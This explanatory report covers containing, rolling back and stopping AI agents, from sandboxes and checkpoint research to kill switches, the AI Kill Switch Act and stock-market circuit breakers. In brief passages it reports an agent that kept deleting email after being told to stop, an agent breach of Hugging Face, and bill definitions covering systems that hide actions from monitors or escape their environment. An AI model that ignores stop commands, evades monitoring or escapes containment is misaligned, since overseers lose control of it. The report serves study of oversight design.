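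The right amount of isolation depends on the user and the task. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a chat product that runs code in a container, a lightweight isolated environment, and keeps the files only for that session. This leaves almost nothing to clean up, but the agent can't work on the user's own files. Cowork, a desktop product for office workers, uses a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user selects. Anthropic chose this because most office workers, unlike many programmers, can't judge whether a technical command is safe.

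### Fewer approval prompts

A command that can't reach anything important doesn't need a person's permission. When Anthropic launched sandboxing for Claude Code in October 2025, it reported that the feature had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic didn't give a sample size or explain how it made the comparison, and its staff's tasks and settings may have suited the sandbox unusually well.

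Claude Code has two sandbox modes with identical file and network limits. One runs sandboxed commands automatically, and the other still asks the user to approve each command, so the sandbox doesn't remove the prompts by itself. It makes it safer to stop asking. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* gives much the same reason for its design, and Cursor also lets users keep manual approval for every action.

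The 84% reduction is in the number of prompts, so it doesn't show whether people judged the remaining ones more carefully or had to reject more finished work later.

### What a checkpoint has to save

Dropping a branch rejects everything on it, whereas a checkpoint, a saved state to which software can return, lets a user keep the work that came before a mistake. But an agent's state includes files, running programs, the conversation the model works from and sometimes a long-term memory, and these depend on each other. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that if software restores only some of them, a running program may still hold in memory the contents of files that no longer exist, or files may have changed since a restored program last read them.

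In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of restoring only part of an agent's state. Their software saves the conversation and the workspace files each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can list earlier checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the files and the conversation, adds the note and lets the agent continue. It takes the results of earlier actions from a log instead of repeating those actions.

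The main test used 82 engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements. After each submission, a program reported the first requirement the agent had failed. A run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed the same one five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, agents completed 62% of the tasks when they continued from where they were, 78% when they started over with notes on their failures, and 88% when they used AgentRewind. Removing one part of AgentRewind at a time gave much worse results.

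| What the agent got back when it rewound | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Earlier files and conversation, plus a note | 88% |
| Earlier files and a note, but the current conversation | 66% |
| Earlier conversation and a note, but the current files | 44% |
| Earlier files and conversation, but no note | 51% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than never rewinding, and so was leaving out the note. The test probably exaggerates how much the note matters, because Zhuang and colleagues set the model to choose its most likely output every time. An agent that returned to the same state with no new information would therefore tend to repeat its mistake. Still, it makes sense to tell an agent what was wrong when rolling it back.

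One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini repaired a software library, then ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. When it carried on, it created replacements that didn't match the originals. When it started over, it recovered the files but lost the repairs, and 26 such attempts failed. AgentRewind returned it to the point just before it ran the tool, which restored the files and kept the repairs.

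Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and continued each from two identical copies, one with AgentRewind and one without rewinding. AgentRewind rescued 30% of the runs, compared with 8% without it. But they designed the 82 tasks so that one step could permanently spoil another, which favours rewinding. On an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised success only from 79% to 83%. In the main test, a program also reported each failure to the agent, and the refund agent would not have such a program.

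### The time and storage that checkpoints take

Copying all of an agent's memory and files at every step would be slow. Dong and colleagues found that an average step by a coding agent changed 12% of its program's memory and about 0.005% of its files, so their system, DeltaBox, saves only the changes. It freezes the current files and puts new edits in a layer on top, so going back only requires switching layers. It also keeps a paused copy of the running program and duplicates that copy to restore the program.

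DeltaBox takes about 11 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, which it does while the agent is already waiting for the model. Restoring one takes 1.9 milliseconds on average, or 9.3 if the paused copy is gone. The other systems in the comparison took between 0.4 and 14 seconds to restore.

A person who clicks "undo" would hardly notice the difference between a two-millisecond restore and a 0.4-second one. The time to save matters more, because the agent saves at every step even if nobody rolls back. E2B, which had the 0.4-second restore, took 1.07 seconds per save, or about 28 seconds over the 26 saves in an average test run. Developers may save less often to avoid that delay, and users would then lose more good work when they roll back.

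Without cleanup, the paused copies increased memory use 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can limit this by discarding copies or by not checkpointing steps that only read files, which made up 77% of the checkpoints in one test. The file system it uses cut the data written to disk per edit from 136 to 27 kilobytes for the smallest files and from 320 to 174 kilobytes for the largest.

### Undoing what an agent remembers

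An agent with long-term memory can carry a false belief into later sessions, even after someone has restored the files. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory each time it changes. Users can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier version, such as the one before a conversation about a trip to Paris. The software compares the request with short descriptions of each change, picks a version and restores it.

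ChronoMem often picks the wrong version to restore. It chose the exact version 20.5% of the time on one set of long conversations, and 33% or 39% of the time on a second benchmark, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct. A rollback also discards all later versions, so a wrong choice can make the user lose good memories. The right version was among the top five candidates 39% of the time on the first benchmark, so showing users a list would help somewhat. Keeping the later versions would make mistakes less harmful.

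Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state worked much better than telling the agent to ignore what it had learned since then. On questions about the first set of conversations, three small models scored between 31% and 39% after a ChronoMem rollback. When they were only told to answer as if the rollback had happened, they scored between 1% and 3%. Larger models might follow that instruction better.

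### Rollbacks called by agents and by people

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to roll back, so its rollbacks aren't human overrides. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. A company that counted every rollback as an override would greatly overstate how often its staff step in.

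Agents can also roll back too early or too late. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can request a rollback but can't perform one itself. A reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions, decides whether to grant the request and also checks the work at intervals without being asked. If the reviewer approves, another component looks for the latest checkpoint that would remove the cause of the failure. The software then restores the environment and the conversation to that checkpoint but keeps a separate memory of lessons. A lesson such as "this tool overwrites its input" is still true after a rollback, but a statement about the environment's state, such as "the order is marked as returned", may not be.

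Yu and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and general research questions. Average success was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, depending on the model. In the science experiments, agents rolled back about once per task. With DeepSeek-V3, they completed 68% of those experiments with no recovery method, 69% with rollback alone, 70% with lessons alone and 77% with both. As with AgentRewind, rolling back helped little unless the agent also kept what it had learned.

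A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent will probably miss many of the same errors. If the refund agent treats a complaint about a lamp as covering the whole order, the reviewer may do the same. People need their own way to roll back such errors, and it should work whether or not the agent detects them.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a menu that lists every prompt the user has sent in the session. The user picks one and restores the files, the conversation or both to that point. Restoring the conversation also puts the old prompt back in the input box, where the user can add a correction. The user doesn't have to ask the agent whether recovery is possible, as Lemkin did when using Replit.

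But the menu undoes only edits that Claude Code made with its own editing tools. It misses files changed by other commands and most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts. A user could therefore restore only part of a project without realising it, the kind of mismatch that hurt performance in the AgentRewind tests. Anthropic's developer toolkit has a function that restores files but leaves the conversation unchanged, so the agent may continue with a record of edits that no longer exist. Claude Code's snapshots cover the latest 100 checkpoints and last about 30 days by default.

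Keeping lessons after a rollback can also be a disadvantage for the user. If a clerk rolls an agent back because the agent has learned something false, a memory like the one Yu and colleagues designed would preserve the false lesson, and the clerk would have to correct it separately.

### Where isolation stops helping

Isolation helps least when the agent's task is to change something outside the sandbox, such as by paying a refund. DeltaBox and AgentRewind don't undo changes on remote services. For those changes, Dong and colleagues suggest delaying output or taking compensating actions.

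Coding tasks need exceptions to sandbox limits. Many tools have to download something, and Docker, which developers use to run containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. When a command fails because of the limits, the agent can ask to run it outside the sandbox, and the user has to judge the request. If the user permanently allows a domain or folder instead, the prompts stop, but the agent can reach more.

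Setting up a sandbox takes some effort. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code on Linux include installing two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a security profile. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, although a company can change this setting. The sandbox covers only commands and the programs they start. To restrict the agent's file-editing tools and MCP servers in the same way, the company has to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

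Sandbox boundaries can also fail. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, but a component it built itself let data out. Discarding the workspace can't recover data that has already left. Strong isolation can also make leaks harder to notice. Companies' security software couldn't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic let administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

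## Kill switches in software operations

Once the refund agent is paying real customers the wrong amounts, a sandbox no longer helps, and someone has to stop the agent. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, have the most practice at stopping software. Google developed the discipline in the early 2000s. One of its basic rules is to stop the harm before finding the cause. If payments start to fail after an update, engineers restore the previous version and study the faulty one later.

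The rule is easy to justify for the refund agent. After the faulty update that makes 40% of refunds wrong, the agent overpays customers by about $33,000 an hour. If engineers leave the agent running while they spend two hours finding the fault, the retailer loses about $67,000. If they stop it first, about 500 customers who would have received the right amount wait up to two hours for their refunds.

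### Flags, rate limits and circuit breakers

A feature flag is a setting that turns a particular piece of code on or off in running software. Engineers can install new code everywhere with the flag off, then turn it on for staff, one region, and eventually everyone. The flag can also serve as a kill switch, which disables a feature, agent or system without a new software release.

A retailer with one switch per feature can turn off part of the agent without stopping all of it. If the update makes the agent misread only orders with several items, a clerk can send those orders to a person and let the agent handle the rest. Narrow switches also help with the problem Herrmann described, that people who have only an emergency stop are reluctant to use it.

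A rate limit caps how many actions the software can take in a period. The refund agent makes about 417 decisions an hour, so the retailer might cap it at 600. If a bug made the agent repeat old refunds thousands of times an hour, the cap would limit the loss until someone noticed. It would not stop the losses from the faulty update, because the agent would still be sending the usual number of refunds.

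A software circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and the software counts the failures. If too many fail, say five of the last 20 calls to the payment company, the breaker opens and the software refuses further calls immediately. After a minute or so it becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. If these succeed the breaker closes again, and otherwise it reopens. (Stock exchanges use the same name for rules that halt trading.)

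Overrides can trigger a circuit breaker, though the breaker itself, like an automatic rollback, isn't an override. Clerks normally reject one or two of the 21 doubtful refunds they read each hour. After the faulty update they would reject about seven, so the breaker could open at seven rejections in an hour. Reaching that count would take about an hour, and by then the $33,000 would be gone. A clerk with a stop button can act much sooner, after seeing three strange refunds in a row.

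The half-open state is also a good model for restarting an agent that a person has stopped. The retailer could release ten refunds and have a clerk spend five minutes reading them. If 40% of refunds were still wrong, a clerk who catches 80% of errors would find at least one bad refund 98% of the time. Ten refunds would be too few to reliably detect a smaller fault, such as an error rate of 2% instead of 1%.

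### Where the software checks the switch

A kill switch is a stored value that has no effect until the agent's software reads it. What it stops depends on where the software reads it.

| Where the software checks | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| When a task starts | Work on new complaints | Tasks already under way, and refunds waiting in the ten-minute hold |
| Before each step | The agent's next action | Requests that have already left |
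| At the gateway, just before the commit | Every payment and email not yet sent | The agent's own work, so proposals pile up |

If the software checks the kill switch only when a task starts, the refunds already in the ten-minute hold still go out after someone presses the switch. With the faulty update, those refunds include $5,600 in overpayments. A check at the gateway stops them. Even with that check, about seven more decisions could take effect if each server keeps its own copy of the setting and refreshes it only once a minute.

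A stop control is least reliable when it is a message in the conversation with the model. In the February 2026 case, Yue had told the agent in the conversation to confirm before acting. By Yue's account, the agent lost that instruction when its software condensed a long session to fit the model's limits. Yue also sent messages from the phone telling the agent to stop, but it went on deleting email. Killing the processes worked because it didn't require the model to read or obey anything.

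The retailer also needs a rule for tasks in progress when the switch is used. Letting each task finish allows more errors, but stopping before the next step leaves jobs half done. A reasonable compromise is to stop at once and put every unfinished task on a list for the clerks, with its decision log entry, so that they can complete or reverse it.

### Failing open and failing closed

Checks can break too, and designers have to decide in advance what happens when they do. A check that fails open lets actions through without checking them, while one that fails closed blocks them. (The terms are confusing next to circuit breakers, because a closed breaker lets calls through.)

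Suppose the retailer's fraud check normally stops four bad refunds an hour, worth $200 each, and it crashes for an hour. Failing open would cost $800, while failing closed would make about 413 other customers wait. Failing closed is therefore better if an hour's delay costs less than about $1.94 per customer. This assumes that fraud stays at its usual level, but someone who knows that the check fails open has a reason to crash it and then claim as many refunds as possible.

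Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between security and reliability. Cloudflare now has its teams make this choice case by case, but only where the software can't fall back on its last working configuration (Cloudflare calls this fallback "fail stale").

Failing stale, or continuing to use the last value read, is risky for a kill switch. If the agent's software loses contact with the store that holds the switch, that value was probably "run", and the software will miss any later change to "stop". The retailer could let the agent rely on the old value for two or three minutes, then have it stop sending refunds but continue reading orders, which does no harm.

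### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report on an outage in which a kill switch worked but took 40 minutes.

Google uses software called Service Control to check that each request to its cloud services is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May engineers added a new quota check and released it region by region. The release caused no problems because only a particular kind of policy change would trigger the new code, and none occurred. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. In each region, the new code tried to use a value that wasn't there, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

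The new code came with what Google calls a "red button", a switch that turns off only that code path. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and started putting the button in place. It was ready at about 25 minutes, and they completed the rollout within 40. Three quarters of that time came after they had found the cause, and Google doesn't explain in its report why the button took so long to prepare.

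The rule of stopping the harm first was probably hard to follow here, because the button turned off only one code path and engineers had to know that this path was faulty before they had a reason to press it. Narrow switches disrupt less than broad ones, but they require more diagnosis. A refund clerk would have the same difficulty choosing between a switch for orders with several items and one for all refunds. It makes sense to press the broad switch first and narrow the stop once the cause is clear.

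Google's report says a feature flag would have let engineers catch the fault in staging, the test environment. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) asks how Google can know this when the fault stayed hidden for two weeks in live use. This is a good objection because a flag exposes a fault only if someone runs the faulty code while the flag is on. A flag could still have limited the damage if Google had turned on the new check in only a few regions by 12 June. Hochstein also finds it odd that the code had a red button but no flag, because in his experience engineers usually build such buttons out of flags.

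Pressing the button didn't end the outage in some of the larger regions, where so many Service Control tasks restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. In us-central1, full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes, as engineers slowed the restarts and sent some traffic to other databases. Service Control lacked the usual precaution, randomised exponential backoff, in which a program waits about twice as long after each failed attempt, plus or minus a random amount, so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. Hochstein points out that a system behaves differently during recovery than in normal operation, which makes this kind of fault hard to test for.

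The refund agent has a smaller version of this problem. After a one-hour stop, 417 complaints are waiting. If the agent works through them in a minute, it may hit the payment company's limits, and clerks will have about 21 doubtful refunds to read at once. Releasing the backlog over several hours would avoid both.

The outage also took down the service Google uses to publish incident notices, so the first notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers who ran their monitoring on Google Cloud lost that too. Google promised to keep its monitoring and communication working during future outages, to make Service Control fail open, and to put every change to critical software behind a flag that is off by default.

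### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Hochstein suspects that most major incidents in very reliable systems involve either a person's attempt to deal with a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a component meant to improve reliability. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 fits both descriptions fairly well.

Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were responding to a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds the contents of each web request for inspection, and to protect more customers, the engineers were raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte in a gradual release. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, and nobody needed it at the time, so they turned it off.

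The engineers used a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving rules quickly. They had used it several times before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never used it on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but because of a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, later code still tried to read the skipped rule's results. There were none, so the code returned an error instead of the web page.

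The switch relied on a configuration system that sent changes to Cloudflare's whole network within seconds. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and took full effect by 08:48. It broke websites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software and a standard set of firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Automatic alerts led engineers to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back a minute later, after about 25 minutes of disruption.

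As in Google's outage, the stop was quick and most of the delay came before it. The change that turned the testing tool back on reached the network in about a minute, but 21 minutes passed between the declaration and the reversal. Cloudflare's account doesn't break down those minutes. The account also shows that a kill switch needs its own undo, because using one changes a live system and can do as much damage as any other change.

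In a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein still favours kill switches, because engineers facing an unexpected failure need as many ways as possible to change how a system behaves. Hochstein adds that every reliability feature brings complexity, which can create new kinds of failure, and warns against reading too much into two large outages within a month. If a company had 12 failures at random times in a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about one in 19,000.

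### Practising the stop

Using a switch in ordinary work lets operators learn before an emergency whether it works, who can reach it and how long it takes. But each use tests only the kind of case it is used on. In the Cloudflare case, engineers had used the switch before, and it still failed on a type of rule they hadn't tried.

The retailer should therefore test every switch on every type of task, including half-finished ones. Turning the refund agent off for ten minutes once a week delays about 69 decisions each time, or 3,600 a year. If each delay cost 10 cents, the total would be $360 a year, which the retailer would recover if the tests shortened one serious fault by a minute. Testing on a small share of complaints first would avoid repeating Cloudflare's mistake.

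Cloudflare has since brought control flags like the one from December into its system for gradual configuration release. Gradual release makes routine use of a switch safer, but it would delay the response to an emergency if the switch had to go through the same stages. A sensible design would apply changes gradually by default and instantly when harm is already under way.

Engineers also need to practise getting access to their tools during an outage. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so an outage of its network can lock engineers out of the tools they need to fix it. Companies usually keep an emergency "break glass" route for this. Before the outages, only a handful of people at Cloudflare could use these routes, which gave access to few tools. Cloudflare has now built backup ways to log in to 18 key services. On 7 April 2026, after exercises with small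 teams, it held a drill with more than 200 staff.

In its announcement, Cloudflare doesn't say how long the staff took to get in or what went wrong, so the drill is stronger evidence of effort than of results. Giving more people emergency access also adds risk, since an attacker could steal any of the additional accounts. Logging every use and making the access expire after a few hours would limit that risk.

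### Who may stop an agent

A clerk who sees something wrong may have a stop button but not be allowed to press it. The override threshold roughly indicates how much authority the clerk should have. Suppose that stopping all refunds for half an hour delays 208 of them, at a cost of $1 each, and prevents about $16,700 in losses if the update really is faulty. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the clerk thinks the chance of such a fault is more than about 1%.

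If the fault is real, waiting for a supervisor's permission costs about $560 a minute. The retailer should therefore let any clerk stop refunds for half an hour without asking, and require a supervisor's permission only to extend the stop. This resembles Herrmann's proposal for truck brakes, with a timer in case people forget. But an agent with a serious fault shouldn't restart just because the half hour has run out, so the software could then release ten trial refunds and wait for a clerk to read them.

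At a threshold of 1%, most stops will turn out to be unnecessary. If managers ask clerks to justify each one, clerks will soon start waiting until they are sure.

The control also has to work wherever the person is. Unlike Yue's messages, a stop button on a phone should change a setting that the gateway reads, and its login shouldn't depend on the agent or the computer running the agent.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI monitors its models' tool use and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. OpenAI sends likely violations of critical security boundaries to its safety, security and research teams, and expects them to pause whatever is affected. The 30-minute aim covers only the alert, and someone still has to read it, believe it and reach the control. A company that wants quick stops should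 therefore also measure the time from the alert to the pause.

### Narrow switches and the AI Kill Switch Act

Politicians have recently used the term "kill switch" much more broadly, to mean a government power to make a company shut down a whole AI model. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from the Georgetown research centre CSET, connects the two meanings by describing possible interventions at many levels, from the chips and buildings that an AI system needs to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has owners who can stop the system, and they may not include the company that developed the model.

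Every level also has narrow and broad options. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections among many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or lose all its power. The appropriate option depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or an account may be enough. An agent that has escaped its environment without its operator noticing may require several broad measures and much more coordination. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend identifying the least disruptive measure that would end the incident, who controls it, how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked.

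If a retailer's refund agent goes wrong, the retailer can turn off refunds. The model's supplier can cut off the retailer's account, which would also stop any other work the retailer does with the model. Shutting down the model would stop every customer's agents, including those working well.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order shut the models down for practically everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. A company can limit such a shutdown to the users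 named in the order only if it has already built a way to cut off those users separately.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Lieu argues that existing law provided no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and that procedures should not be invented during an emergency.

The sponsors' text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The term includes interference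 with a lawful shutdown order, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, and a system hiding its actions from a monitor.

Following such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could request reconsideration within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

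In another Lawfare article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that proposals for AI kill switches leave unclear who would trigger them, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified. The Act is clear about who would trigger them, but looser than its sponsors suggest about what they would shut off. Lieu describes the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The text requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, but it doesn't require the Secretary to try a restriction first. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider slowing a model down, disabling one capability and moving users to an earlier version, but the rules could leave these measures out.

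The Act is vaguest about when a shutdown would be justified. The thresholds for deaths and the $100 million of damage are high, but the Act sets no minimum harm for concealment or for a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. An agent that altered one safety restriction without permission could meet that definition. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over something so small, but a company might have to comply for weeks before a court decided. The Act also doesn't say when an order would expire.

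The Act might not cover one of the incidents that prompted it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) says the bill addresses the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent built on OpenAI's models. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The Act covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

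The strongest part of the Act is probably the duty to have working controls, including ones that suspend a single account or pattern of use. Operators need these whether or not the government issues an order. The Secretary may verify compliance after an order, by inspection if necessary, but the Act doesn't require companies to practise using the controls beforehand. Customers would need to prepare too. If a shutdown sent all the retailer's complaints to people, and each took three minutes to handle, the retailer would need 21 clerks working at any given time.

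By late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted to pass the bill in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

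## Trading halts, order limits and cancelled trades

The AI Kill Switch Act is vague about when a shutdown would be justified and how long it could last. Stock market rules set both in advance. If the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in every US stock normally stops for 15 minutes and then resumes, without anyone having to decide. This halt is one of the broadest of several controls on automated trading. The narrowest checks individual orders before they leave the broker.

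### From one order to the whole market

In November 2010 the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The rule requires automatic controls that block orders with an implausible price or size, orders that look like duplicates, and orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

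The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) requires similar limits for algorithmic trading and adds one on repetition. After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch off automatically until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm can still send an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances and for that one trade. Risk staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This makes releasing an order harder than blocking one, as suggested earlier for the refund clerk's screen.

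The EU regulation also requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet traded. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset, though this doesn't have to be done with a single button. Monitoring software must raise alerts within five seconds. The kill function doesn't cancel completed trades, so the firm also needs a plan for the shares it is left holding.

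The next layer covers one stock at a time. Under the US "limit up-limit down" (LULD) Plan, most large companies' shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. For a share at $25, the limits are $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to the lower limit, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw those offers, which keeps a single stray order from stopping trading. If any offers remain, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

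A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading market-wide for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

Exchanges can also cancel trades that were clearly erroneous, such as those at absurd prices. Some shares traded at one cent during a crash that lasted minutes on 6 May 2010, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advice from investment and trading firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, read here in the copy kept by the FCA, the British regulator, requires EU trading venues to have a policy on cancelling orders and trades that covers timing. Timing matters because a buyer may resell the shares within seconds, and cancelling the first trade then leaves the buyer owing shares to someone else. Like other compensating actions, cancellation gets harder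 as more people act on the mistake.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because it had no automatic limit on its order router, SMARS. SMARS split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

SMARS still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which no longer worked properly after the move.

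In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. Knight staged the installation over several days, but this did not expose the fault, much as in Google's outage, because the orders that would trigger it only began to arrive on 1 August.

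From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares short.

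Senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the positions grew steadily, they would have passed the limit within a second. Knight's monitoring tool showed the positions but not the limits, raised no alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

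Knight had no procedure for such incidents, and the SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Site reliability engineers also usually begin by restoring the previous version, but this is safe only if someone knows that version works. Knight's previous version contained the fault, so orders now activated Power Peg on those seven servers too. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the losses whatever the cause.

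The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for its order router, SMARS. A control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could have caught the fault almost immediately. Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for a year, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about the firm's controls in March. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

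Knight had also missed an earlier chance to review its controls. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight's orders also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Cancelling all 4 million trades would have reversed deals with people who might already have acted on them, so an automatic stop in the first minute would have helped far more than any later correction.

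### The four halts of March 2020

Market-wide halts are rare. Before 2020 they had occurred on only one day, in October 1997. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, 7% falls in the S&P 500 triggered halts on four days within two weeks.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
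| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism worked well. All of the more than 9,000 stocks and similar securities stopped trading, and every S&P 500 stock had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Options trading stopped slightly later, and exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades made after the halts began, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the current rules permanent.

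It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to, because prices became steadier afterwards, but the SEC found this evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Prices also normally become steadier after the first part of the day. Some stocks became more volatile after reopening. The SEC approved the rules partly because the halts had done no apparent harm.

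*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that immediately after the halts, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, with more purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest. On balance, the study favours the halts.

Regulators have also had trouble keeping the thresholds at a sensible level. In 1988 the first rules set the thresholds at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, which then meant 12% and 19%. Share prices rose so much that by July 1996 a fall of 250 points was about 4.5%. Regulators raised the thresholds, but the halt of October 1997 still came after a fall of 4.5%. Trading resumed half an hour later, the market fell to the second threshold, and exchanges closed for the day with the index down about 7%. The next thresholds, starting at 10%, were too high to stop the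 9% crash of May 2010. The current thresholds date from 2012.

### The magnet effect

A halt can also change how people trade before it happens. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier, which makes prices move more. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold that triggers the halt seems to attract the price.

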